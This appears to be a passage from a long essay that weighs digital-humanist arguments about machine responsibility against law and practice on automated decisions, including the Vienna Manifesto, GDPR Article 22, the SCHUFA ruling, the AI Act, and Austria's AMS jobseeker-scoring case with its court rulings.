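No proof found by a machine could contradict Gödel's theorem, which limits every consistent formal system of the relevant kind. But such proofs do count against inferring from the theorem that humans have a special power of mathematical insight. If a machine finds a new and correct proof, the theorem evidently did not prevent it from doing so. Searle's argument is unaffected, since he granted from the start that a machine could perform such tasks. Some of the book's simpler examples are also out of date. Nida-Rümelin and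 Weidenfeld wrote that software fails at the picture puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, but programs can now solve many of them.

### Reasoning well and being responsible

The 2018 argument conflates the claim that machines cannot match human reasoning with the claim that they cannot bear responsibility. In *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, Nida-Rümelin moves within a few paragraphs from Gödel to the demand that people not "duck away" from responsibility, as if Gödel's work in logic supported that ethical demand.

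Responsibility depends on whether someone can understand a demand for reasons, reconsider her aims, feel guilt and make amends, rather than on how well she calculates or reasons. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any accountant, but nobody blames it for a false tax return. A mediocre doctor may reason worse than the best software and still be fully responsible for his patients.

The book's chapter on moral dilemmas comes close to this point. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, an SS doctor at Auschwitz forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live. She never forgives herself and eventually takes her own life. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld suggest that computers cannot model such cases because programs give unambiguous results. This argument is the weaker one, since a program can easily report that two duties conflict and that neither cancels the other.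 Their observation that nobody expects a robot to feel guilty for the rest of its existence is more convincing.

Suppose the woman with heart failure dies in her third week at home. Her daughter can ask the doctor why he advised as he did. He can explain, regret his advice and treat the next patient differently, and he can lose his licence if he was negligent. A chatbot has no licence to lose, and although it can write a moving apology, there is no good evidence that it regrets anything.

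The second claim therefore still holds without the first, but in a more limited form. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld concede in a late chapter that no principled argument confines feelings, beliefs and intentions to biological matter, and that software may one day have them. Staudacher likewise does not rule out that AI systems in the distant future could have reason, freedom and autonomy much as people do. Their case is about today's machines and has to be checked again as machines change, whereas a successful argument from Gödel would have set a permanent boundary.

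Staudacher says that ChatGPT and AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, only pursue goals that others have given them and cannot question those goals. It is not obvious how to check this, because a chatbot will criticise its own instructions if a user asks it to. This raises Searle's problem again, since the chatbot may be questioning its instructions or only imitating someone who does.

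The book's argument also depends on a disputed claim about free will, that the result of a person's deliberation must be open beforehand. Compatibilists, who the book acknowledges dominate the current debate, hold that a person can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine what she does. If they are right, running on an algorithm does not by itself disqualify a machine from being responsible. Otherwise, somebody has to show that human deliberation escapes such causes, and the book mostly appeals to people's image of themselves as free. The claim about responsibility would be safer if it rested on what present machines lack, such as the ability to feel guilt or make amends.

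### The Kantian reading

In *Digital Technology*, an article in the *Kantian Journal*, the University of Vienna philosopher Ludwig Nagl (2022) offers a way to distinguish machines from people that does not depend on Gödel. He regards algorithms as what Kant called imperatives of skill, which are instructions for reaching an end, whether or not the end is good. In Kant's example, a physician's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's for killing him are equally good as instructions. Software that calculates a safe dose of morphine for the woman with heart failure could also help someone calculate a fatal one.

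Algorithms are therefore heteronomous, meaning that their ends come from someone else. Nagl considers what engineers call an autonomous system to be an automatism guided by sensors. He concludes that people have to discuss both the rules inside the software and the laws and policies that govern its use.

Nagl sympathises with digital humanism but thinks that Nida-Rümelin has misread Kant. Nida-Rümelin agrees with Kant that a reasonable person does not simply follow the desire of the moment, yet he dismisses Kant's ethics as a rigid rationalism that ignores concrete situations. Nagl answers that this leaves out Kant's account of moral judgement, and recommends the work of Barbara Herman and Allen Wood, two American interpreters of Kant. The dispute makes some difference to how a doctor would decide, though on either view the doctor could not leave the decision to the value of *w*. Nida-Rümelin's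 doctor has to fit together a wish, a promise and a daughter's exhaustion, while a Kantian doctor would start from the woman's dignity and ask what each of these requires of someone who must never treat her merely as a means.

Nagl's account suggests that a chatbot refusing to explain how to poison someone is carrying out norms its makers gave it, even if it can adapt them to new data and seems to judge ends as well as means. People also get their first norms from others, so the difference must lie in what people can do with those norms later. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld make a similar point with Aristotle, for whom character depends on a person's own decisions as well as on upbringing and habit.

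### Nida-Rümelin on generative AI

In *What is digital humanism*, Nida-Rümelin restates the argument for the age of ChatGPT and leaves out Gödel and Searle. He warns against two opposite mistakes, animism and mechanism. Animism here means treating ChatGPT as a knowledgeable and benevolent adviser that understands the user's questions. Mechanism is the conclusion that people are nothing more than digital networks. If mechanism were true, he argues, there would be no open-ended deliberation, and personal responsibility would be obsolete.

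This shows what people would have to give up if they accepted mechanism, but is not evidence that mechanism is false. Nida-Rümelin also treats deliberation as the ability that sets people apart, since many animals share feelings such as fear and joy. That emphasis is awkward now because chatbots imitate written deliberation very well. To support his claim about responsibility, he might do better to stress the feelings that people share with other animals and that chatbots, as far as anyone can tell, do not have.

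In the bidt interview he calls ChatGPT a "plagiarism machine" that pulls information from sources. Language models can reproduce passages from their training data, but they normally compose text piece by piece from learned patterns, and much of that text appears in no source. His argument holds without the insult, because a doctor who follows a chatbot's wholly original advice is as responsible for doing so as one who copies a textbook.

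### Whether responsibility stays with people

The fifth step also contains a gap. If no machine can take on responsibility, it does not follow that some person has it. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld themselves give a good example. An insurance employee misunderstood a customer and entered partial coverage that the customer had not asked for. The company's software put the contract into effect without his signature and began to debit his account. When he blocked the payments, it sent reminders and then threats of legal action. This went on for weeks, although everyone he had dealt with agreed that it was a simple mistake, until he reached someone by telephone who could intervene. The company later admitted that no person had made the decisions behind the letters.

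The book warns of an economy made up of such processes, "for which there would be no human responsibility at all". That outcome would be impossible if responsibility stayed with people automatically, so the argument's fifth step is better understood as a demand that companies and legislators ensure someone can always be held responsible. Meeting it would also prevent what philosophers call responsibility gaps. The book accordingly calls for new rules on product responsibility and a right to speak to a real person.

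## The Vienna Manifesto's rule on decisions that affect rights, since 2019

One of the eleven principles in the Vienna Manifesto, published a year after *Digitaler Humanismus*, is that humans must make decisions that could affect human rights. This goes further than a right to speak to someone, since a customer who reaches a person by telephone may learn that this person can't change anything. European law already contained a narrower rule of the same kind, and judges have since had to work out how it applies to loans and contracts.

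### What the rule demands

TU Wien's Vienna Manifesto requires that people make all decisions with "the potential to affect individual or collective human rights". It holds them responsible and accountable for those decisions, and states that automated systems "should only support human decision making, not replace it".

The rule covers any decision with the "potential" to affect human rights, however small or unlikely the effect. Human rights include privacy, free expression, property, work, education and social security, so almost any decision could affect one of them. Changing a town's bus timetable, for example, may make it harder for someone to keep her job. The rule also requires that people "continue" to make such decisions, but software was already making some of them in 2019. Banks, for instance, had long let it block suspicious card payments. The wording leaves unclear whether people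 should take such decisions back.

Nida-Rümelin's argument supports the demand for accountability, but the Manifesto doesn't identify the decision maker. If a benefits office wrongly stops a payment, the decision maker could be the clerk who signed the letter, the manager who bought the software or the minister who cut the number of clerks. Blaming the clerk would be unfair if she had two minutes for each file and couldn't see how the software reached its result.

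The distinction between supporting a decision and replacing it is the hardest part of the rule to apply. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to use generative AI in rulings on unemployment benefit claims. The software would analyse the hearing transcript and the evidence, and recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee would review the recommendation and sign it if she agreed. If she disagreed, she would revise the document and the department would investigate the discrepancy. The purpose was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

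Nobody can study a hearing transcript in five minutes, and a referee who disagrees with the software creates extra work for herself and triggers an investigation, while agreeing takes only a signature. This is formally decision support, but the Manifesto contains no test that would show whether the referee or the software decides.

A plain-language version from TU Wien forbids organisations to hand a decision "entirely" to machines if it can "seriously" affect people's rights, and its examples include welfare and police work. "Seriously" supplies the threshold missing from the original, but "entirely" makes the rule much weaker than the original, because Nevada's plan would satisfy it. Prem reads the original as a call for computer-supported decisions in place of entirely machine-made ones whenever people are affected, whether or not a right is at stake. People within the movement have thus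 stated its rule in at least three ways, and an organisation could comply with one while breaking another.

### A spam filter, a loan and a welfare cut

A spam filter decides which messages reach a person. If it hides a reply to a job application, it affects the applicant's correspondence and perhaps her livelihood, so the original rule applies. Yet obeying the rule would mean paying strangers to read everyone's mail, which would harm privacy far more than the filter does. Most people accept the filter because its mistakes are usually minor and they can check the spam folder themselves. The Manifesto mentions neither how serious a mistake is nor how easily it can be reversed, although both seem to matter more here than who made the decision.

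There is no general human right to a loan, but a bank that refuses one may be discriminating or keeping a family out of a home. The rule therefore covers a mortgage application more clearly than a customer's request to pay a shop for shoes next month, even if the same software refuses both. The bank could comply by having an officer consider each mortgage application, but the wording does not clearly prevent it from having her approve a list of refusals every evening instead.

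Cutting a welfare benefit is the clearest case of a decision that affects rights. *Taming the Digital Leviathan* notes that both the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the United Nations covenant on economic and social rights recognise a right to social security. Suppose software stops a mother's benefit because it has recorded another woman's wages as hers. She may be unable to pay her rent before anyone corrects the mistake, so a caseworker should check the file before the payment stops. The same reasoning does not apply when software grants a benefit. An office that pays child allowance automatically after a birth also makes a decision that affects the right to social security, but few parents would rather wait for a clerk to approve it. The rule would make more sense if it distinguished decisions that take something away from decisions that give people what they are owed.

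### A right to a human decision

The Manifesto places a duty on those who make decisions. Some lawyers have considered a corresponding right for the person affected, which she could claim in court and perhaps also waive. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) examines a version that would let someone who is to receive a benefit or face coercion insist that a person decide, not a purely automated process. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejects such a general right but opens with a case that shows its appeal. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious official looked into the result.

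Three arguments support the right. Taylor could have told a person that the record was not hers, but a program that only collects data could not consider her objection. She could also have demanded reasons from an official who was accountable for the refusal. The third argument, from dignity, goes further because it would apply even if the check had been correct. On this view, when people could lose their homes or freedom, society owes them the attention of someone who understands what that loss means. Weizenbaum made much the same claim about judges.

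One argument against the rule is that officials have prejudices, two officials may treat the same file differently, and applicants wait while they work. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, the city returned to human decisions and found defective pipes at a far lower rate, which left the people who drank the water worse off.

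Huq considers four possible justifications for a general right: overall accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the quality of the state's reasoning and wider social harms. He concludes that none of them is sufficient. He also questions the contrast between human and machine decisions, because people choose the data and the goal of a machine-learning system. The difference is therefore more about when people take part than whether they do. The point is sound, but the timing matters a great deal to Taylor, because a programmer who chose the data two years earlier could not have heard her objection.

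In place of a human decision, Huq proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". Statisticians call a score calibrated if its predictions match what happens, so that

P(default | score = *s*) = *s*

for every score *s*. If software gives 1,000 borrowers a 10% risk of default, about 100 of them should default. This is a property of groups. If the software has confused one of the 1,000 with a stranger of the same name, the result for the group hardly changes, and she still loses the loan. Huq means more by the phrase than statistics, since he wants courts to enforce the right and thinks it can deal with due process, privacy and discrimination. But the protection Taylor needed came from somebody checking her file, which good calibration alone does not provide.

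The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* supports Huq's position and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that people's flaws don't show that machines would decide better, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This objection is stronger for decisions about prison sentences than for decisions about water pipes.

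In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose another approach, an individual right to contest decisions made by AI, modelled on due process. For example, suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 applications a month. If a caseworker spends 20 minutes on each, the office needs about 3,300 hours. If software decides first and 3% of applicants object, caseworkers can spend two hours on each objection and still need only 600 hours. Applicants who object get a more careful hearing, and the others get a faster answer. But people who are ill, frightened or unable to read the letter may never object, however wrong the decision is.

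A right to contest would meet much of the demand to be heard and to have someone answer. It would not satisfy those who think dignity requires a person to decide from the start. There is a good practical reason to side with them on welfare cuts, because a family may go without money during an appeal. For an ordinary refusal of credit, a prompt and serious review seems enough.

Any new human right also needs political support. Shany (2023) takes the right to a human decision as a test case and finds that advocates of new human rights have generally relied on moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political backing. This finding describes past practice and does not prove that a right is justified. Part of the right to a human decision is already law in Europe.

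### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by a law that lays down suitable safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

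Article 22 is narrower than the Manifesto at almost every point. Misfiling an email will rarely have a significant enough effect for the article to apply. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is one of the regulation's examples of a covered decision, but the applicant may have consented to it. Stopping a benefit, the Manifesto's clearest case, has legal effects and is therefore covered, but a government can create its own exception by passing a law that authorises the practice.

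The word "solely" leaves another loophole, because an employer or a bank could add a person who signs whatever the software produces. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* says there is no guidance on what counts as a significant effect or on how to judge the quality of human review. That is true of the legal article itself but too sweeping as a description of European practice. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in February 2018 require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, and do not accept a token gesture. Outsiders still have difficulty proving that a review was a token one.

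### The SCHUFA ruling

A lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA places a person in a group with similar characteristics and uses the group's behaviour to predict how likely the person is to repay. When the woman, identified in court papers as OQ, asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method. It kept the factors and their weights secret and said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

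This left her with nobody to ask for an explanation. Whoever makes an automated decision must give the person affected meaningful information about the logic behind it. SCHUFA had that information but denied making any decision, while the lender had made the decision but generally would not have had the information. The EU's highest court ruled on the case on 7 December 2023.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that refusing credit was the kind of decision Article 22 covers. The difficulty was whether a score could itself be a decision. The CJEU relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score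 was too low. It held that calculating a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise companies could avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another send the letter.

The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle and applies even if the person affected never invokes it. Where a state authorises automated decisions by law, the safeguards must include at least human intervention and a chance to express one's view and to challenge the decision. These requirements limit how far a government can exempt its own benefits office.

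The ruling supplies something like the missing test for telling support from replacement, because it considers how much the machine's output determines the result, not only whether a person is involved at the end of the process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2016 when, as Huq recounts, it held that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely remain in the community.

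But the test is hard to apply between the extremes. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score plainly draws strongly on the score. The judges gave no figure that would settle the matter for a bank that refuses 70. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, since an officer may sign without reading or may read every file and find that the score was right. To tell which, an inspector would have to look at how the officer works, for example how long she takes, what information she sees and what happens when she disagrees. The ruling also does not directly settle cases in which the software and the reviewer belong to the same office, as in Nevada's plan, because the judges were closing a gap between separate companies.

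### The right to an explanation

A person can contest a score only if she can find out what went into it. The same court addressed this in its Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment of 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had rated the customer's finances inadequate in an automated assessment.

The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to the personal data. A complex formula is not enough, because most people could not use it. The judges suggested that a company might instead show how much different data would have changed the result. For instance, it might tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. If she had in fact lived there for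 ten years, she would then know that the company's data was wrong.

A company that wants to protect a trade secret must submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. A refusal like SCHUFA's is therefore no longer final. But an explanation doesn't justify the decision. The applicant may learn that her recent move counted against her and reasonably ask why it should, and the company may have no better answer than that people who move frequently have defaulted more in the past.

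### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. High-risk uses include assessing whether individuals are creditworthy and whether they qualify for public benefits. For identifying people remotely by face or other bodily features, the act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

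The EU AI Act specifies what human oversight requires but, unlike the Manifesto, does not reserve the decision for a person. A bank can comply with Article 14 and still let software refuse loans, as long as someone can monitor the software and intervene, and Article 22 of the GDPR permits the automated decision.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Skitka's follow-up experiment with students suggests that such awareness will help only partly. Researchers have since tested whether human review works in real offices, starting with an Austrian system for jobseekers. More fundamentally, Edward Lee, who co-wrote the Manifesto, has questioned the assumption behind such rules that people have firm control over technology.

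The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before that date through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission had wanted a conditional start. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026), Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both insisted on fixed dates:

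| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as software that scores borrowers | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2028 |

The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) reports that legislators adopted the AI part of the package on 29 June. So until December 2027, someone refused a loan by software has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

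### The proposal to change Article 22

The Commission has also proposed rewriting that protection, Article 22, in the other part of its Digital Omnibus, presented in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, says the proposal turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, gives the same interpretation. Both organisations campaign against the change, but a document from the governments' side confirms that the article's structure could have changed.

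The Commission also wants to loosen the exception for contracts. On a strict reading, a bank that employs loan officers cannot call an automated refusal "necessary", because an officer could have made the decision. Under the proposal, the bank could rely on the exception anyway. EDRi fears that automated decisions would become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

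Governments resisted part of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise in the Council that appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April on a second compromise, confirms that the prohibition with limited exceptions would stay. But the looser reading of "necessary" survived in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide how an EU law is interpreted. An online lender could then automate its refusals without asking for consent, but would still have to offer human intervention afterwards. That would bring European credit decisions closer to a right to contest and further from the Manifesto's rule that a person decides first.

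The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, though the German objections he describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. In Parliament, a joint draft report from June largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can the two sides negotiate a final text. Until that text takes effect, Article 22 applies in its original wording, as the court interpreted it in the SCHUFA case.

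## Whether human review works: the Austrian jobseeker system and later tests

Two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, Austrian judges had to apply it to the country's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS). The AMS calculated a score predicting whether a jobseeker would find work, and it also employed the people who reviewed that score. It maintained that a caseworker would have the final say on every prediction. The case is therefore a good test of the Vienna Manifesto's view that machines should support human decisions and not replace them.

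### How the system sorted jobseekers

The AMS announced the system in October 2018 and began testing it the following month. Nearly a million people in Austria are out of work at some point each year, according to *Jedem Arbeitslosen das Seine?*, a Wiener Zeitung commentary published before the planned launch. The AMS had more and more clients and a stagnating budget, and it wanted to spend its money on the people a course would help most.

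*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) reconstructed the system from technical papers and the AMS's answers to official inquiries. The software used a jobseeker's age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupational group, earlier career and time registered with the AMS, as well as the state of the regional labour market. The AMS took this information from clients and from social security records. It also had the right to collect data on how employers recruit, but left this out. If local firms were reluctant to hire women over fifty, the software could record this only as a disadvantage of those women.

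Each characteristic had a positive or negative weight. The software added up a person's weights to get a sum *s* and converted it into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

It did this twice for each person, once for her chance of at least 90 days' unsubsidised work within seven months and once for her chance of at least 180 days' within two years. The two results determined her group:

| Group | Predicted chance of work | Planned support |
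|---|---|---|
| A | 66% or more over seven months | Fewer courses, because the AMS expected these people to find work anyway |
| B | Everyone in neither A nor C | Most of the money for courses and programmes |
| C | 25% or less over two years | Fewer courses, and supervision by an outside institution |

The system had separate models for people with complete records, people with fragmented ones, people with a "migration background" and young adults. Each came in versions for twelve stages of unemployment and the two time spans, making 96 models in total. Jobseekers under 25 were to keep full support whatever their group.

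In the example model that the developer published, being a woman had a weight of −0.14. Care duties counted only for women, which the president of the AMS justified by saying that they hardly affected men's prospects. If the two-year model used the same weight, a man with a 27% chance would be in group B, while a woman with an otherwise identical record would have a 24% chance and be in group C. Near the upper threshold, a man with a 67% chance of work within seven months would be in group A, while an otherwise identical woman would have a 64% chance and be in group B, where she would receive more support. The weight would therefore reduce women's support mainly when their prospects were already poor.

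The AMS said that such weights reflected the "harsh reality" of the labour market. A forecast that ignored discrimination by employers would be less accurate, but accuracy is a poor defence of giving someone fewer courses because employers discriminate against her. The Wiener Zeitung commentary pointed out that the AMS had always sorted people into target groups, such as older or long-term unemployed people, and that each group implied a forecast. But an office can respond to a forecast of poor job prospects by helping someone more, and the AMS planned to help group C less.

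It justified this plan by its experience that expensive programmes did little for people with very good or very bad prospects. *Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation published by the Austrian research institute WIFO, however, found no systematic evidence that programmes work less well for people with low predicted chances than for those with medium ones, and shifting money from one group to the other did not bring the expected gains. A caseworker could move a client out of group C but could not change the rule that group C received less, so correcting every wrong score would still have left that mistake in place.

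### The caseworker's task

The developer's first paper did not explain how caseworkers would use the score. After public criticism, a second paper called the score a "second opinion" and warned against letting it become the first opinion. The AMS expected caseworkers to account for factors the software left out, such as a client's motivation, debts, addiction or housing problems. They would also have to tell the client which group the software had suggested and which factors had mattered most, discuss the result, and give reasons if they overruled it.

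All of this takes time, and consultations in Austria were already short. The ministry responsible hoped the system would save money and staff. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, a study of how the system treated different groups, describes one of the system's aims as enabling caseworkers to assess clients in the shortest possible time and handle more of them. Reviewing the score carefully would have meant spending longer on each client, which conflicted with that aim.

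She would also have had trouble knowing which scores to correct. The developer reported that between 81% and 91% of the predictions for group C were right, depending on the model and the region. So of every 100 people in that group, between 9 and 19 found at least six months' work within two years. Training could warn a caseworker about these errors but couldn't tell her which people had been misclassified. No comparable figures were available for group B.

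Caseworkers, however, had information that the software lacked. The software divided occupations into production and services, and it recorded health impairments as yes or no. A caseworker talking to a carpenter with a bad knee could find out whether he was able to teach apprentices or draw up plans. The software would have treated him like any other production worker with an impairment.

Allhutter and colleagues cite a study of a similar profiling system in Poland, which found that users hardly ever changed the group the system suggested. In Austria, though, the AMS reported that caseworkers judged their clients' chances more pessimistically than the software did, and it took this as a sign that the software was more objective. Allhutter and colleagues suggest that the caseworkers may have been more cautious about people at risk of long-term unemployment. Either way, human review would not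 necessarily have favoured jobseekers, because a pessimistic caseworker could have moved them down as well as up.

### The ban and the court rulings

On 16 August 2020, Austria's data protection authority prohibited the system from 1 January 2021, the day the AMS wanted to make it compulsory, unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority argued that the law on the AMS described the service's tasks but did not authorise this kind of profiling. It also considered the score an automated decision. Internal guidelines left the final decision to caseworkers, but the authority did not regard these guidelines as binding on the AMS and saw no way for an outsider to enforce them.

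The Federal Administrative Court, which hears appeals against such orders, lifted the ban on 18 December 2020. It held that clear guidelines and training left the decision with the caseworkers. The authority had objected that short consultations might lead them to adopt the score routinely. The judges replied that this concerned how well the AMS enforced its rules, not whether the processing was lawful. How caseworkers would use the score in practice therefore played almost no part in the ruling.

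The authority appealed to the country's highest administrative court, and on 21 December 2023 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023) overturned the lower court's decision. It agreed with the AMS that existing law was clear enough about which data the service could process and why. But it held that a score can be an automated decision even when a caseworker has the final say, as the bank did on the loan in the SCHUFA case. Guidelines and training might show that the score was not the only basis for a decision, but it could still be the decisive one. The lower court had not established which other factors caseworkers considered or how much weight they gave them, so it had to examine the case again. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof saw nothing in the law on the AMS that would permit using the score if it proved decisive.

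On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again found for the AMS. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* describes the arrangements that persuaded the court. Caseworkers had to interview each jobseeker before assessing them and could see an explanation of the jobseeker's classification. If they doubted the score, they could ask a designated colleague to check it. The software could not overwrite caseworkers' corrections, and the AMS recorded them so that it could intervene if a caseworker accepted every score. Each office also had an ombudsperson for complaints. The court concluded that the caseworkers' part in the decision was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature".

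The ruling also gives a milder picture of group C. According to PPC Land, its members would have had access to 90 to 95% of support measures and missed only expensive specialised training. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier plans to give the group less support and send it to an outside institution. The plans may have changed, or one account may count the measures a person can apply for while the other counts the money spent on that person.

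The court did not allow a further ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) interprets the ruling as supporting the system's continued use. But VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had been obliged to delete all the data and that the project had definitively ended.

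By September 2026 Austrians were debating a government bill to amend the general law on administrative procedure. The Economic Chamber spoke of AI-supported decisions in simple, standardised mass procedures. The digital rights group epicenter.works (2026), which opposes the bill, says the bill would also allow fully automated decisions without requiring a human to decide at the end, and would not restrict them to simple cases. If the group is right, offices could make decisions without even the disputed final say that the AMS gave its caseworkers.

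### Whether the last word was real

AMS caseworkers had the authority to change a score, and their corrections would have lasted. They were also better protected than the referee in Nevada's plan, whose disagreement with the software would trigger an investigation. The AMS intended to look for caseworkers who agreed with the scores too often, which few organisations do.

But the system never went into compulsory use, so the judges were assessing rules, training and a pilot, not the daily work of a whole service under pressure to save money. They saw no sign that caseworkers would treat the score as decisive, but this is weak evidence of how caseworkers would have behaved with full waiting rooms and several years' experience of mostly accurate scores. The critics' evidence was similarly limited, because Allhutter and colleagues studied documents and drew on experience from abroad.

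Records from the pilot might have shown how often caseworkers changed a score, in which direction, and whether they were right, judging by the client's later career. The AMS had to delete its data, so probably no one can find out now. Caseworkers legally had the final say, but nobody showed how often they would have used that power or how well.

The duty to justify an override would have protected jobseekers from arbitrary changes, but it may also have made overrides rarer, because a caseworker who agreed with the software had less to explain. An office could remove this imbalance by asking for a short reason in both cases, or by hiding the score until the caseworker has recorded her own assessment, though either would reduce the time the software saves.

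### Green's critique of oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies from various countries. Some restricted decisions made without human involvement, some required officials to keep their discretion, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require. They follow bad advice from algorithms and override good advice, and training or explanations do not reliably prevent either mistake.

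His second conclusion, more troubling for a movement that wants people to stay responsible, is that requiring human oversight can make it easier for a government to adopt a faulty system. Officials can promise that somebody will catch the mistakes, and if nobody does, the blame falls on the employee who signed rather than on those who chose the software. Some of this happened in the AMS case. When critics pointed to weaknesses in the software, the service's president replied that caseworkers should correct them. Allhutter and her colleagues also argue that calling the score a second opinion helped the AMS avoid safeguards that apply only to fully automated decisions.

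Green proposes that before an agency introduces an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all, provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and submit both to public review and approval. Under this rule, the AMS would have had to test whether caseworkers notice wrong scores and, before reducing courses for group C, whether courses really help that group less. This could delay useful systems as well as harmful ones, and an agency may need a trial to collect the evidence. A small trial would solve the second problem, provided the agency published the results and was prepared to abandon the system. Politicians should apply the same standard to existing procedures, since unaided caseworkers also make mistakes that nobody counts.

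### How review can add errors

Suppose software decides 1,000 applications for a benefit and gets 100 of them wrong. Officials review all 1,000. They notice and correct 30 of the mistakes, but they also change 45 decisions that were right. The number of errors is now

100 − 30 + 45 = 115.

The officials have worked conscientiously and helped 30 people, but the office makes more mistakes than it would have without their changes. A manager who hears only about the 30 corrections may conclude that review is working well. To judge that, she would need to look at all 75 changes, of which only 40% were improvements. When there are only two possible outcomes, review reduces errors only if more than half of the changes are right.

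How well review works also depends on the software. In the example, the officials correct 30% of the wrong decisions and spoil 5% of the right ones. If they keep the same rates but use worse or better software, the results are as follows:

| Software's errors in 1,000 cases | Corrected | Newly introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 90 | 35 | 245 |
| 100 | 30 | 45 | 115 |
| 40 | 12 | 48 | 76 |

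The same officials greatly reduce errors when the software is bad but nearly double them when it is good, because better software leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more correct decisions that they can wrongly change. If the software makes only 40 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and the officials correct 12 of them, they can wrongly change at most 12 of the 960 correct decisions without adding errors overall.

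Counting errors also treats them all as equally serious. If the 30 corrections restored benefits to people who would otherwise have lost their homes, and the 45 new mistakes each gave someone a small sum they were not entitled to, most people would prefer the 115 errors to the 100. An office should therefore decide which mistakes it most wants to avoid before it judges its reviewers.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

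Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, three researchers at MIT, combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations, a difference researchers usually call small. The combination did better than people alone, by a larger margin.

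Both results fit the example of the 1,000 applications. If the officials would have made 200 mistakes without the software, then making 115 with it is a clear improvement, but still worse than the 100 the software would make alone. A company selling the software could accurately cite the first comparison, and an opponent of human review could accurately cite the second.

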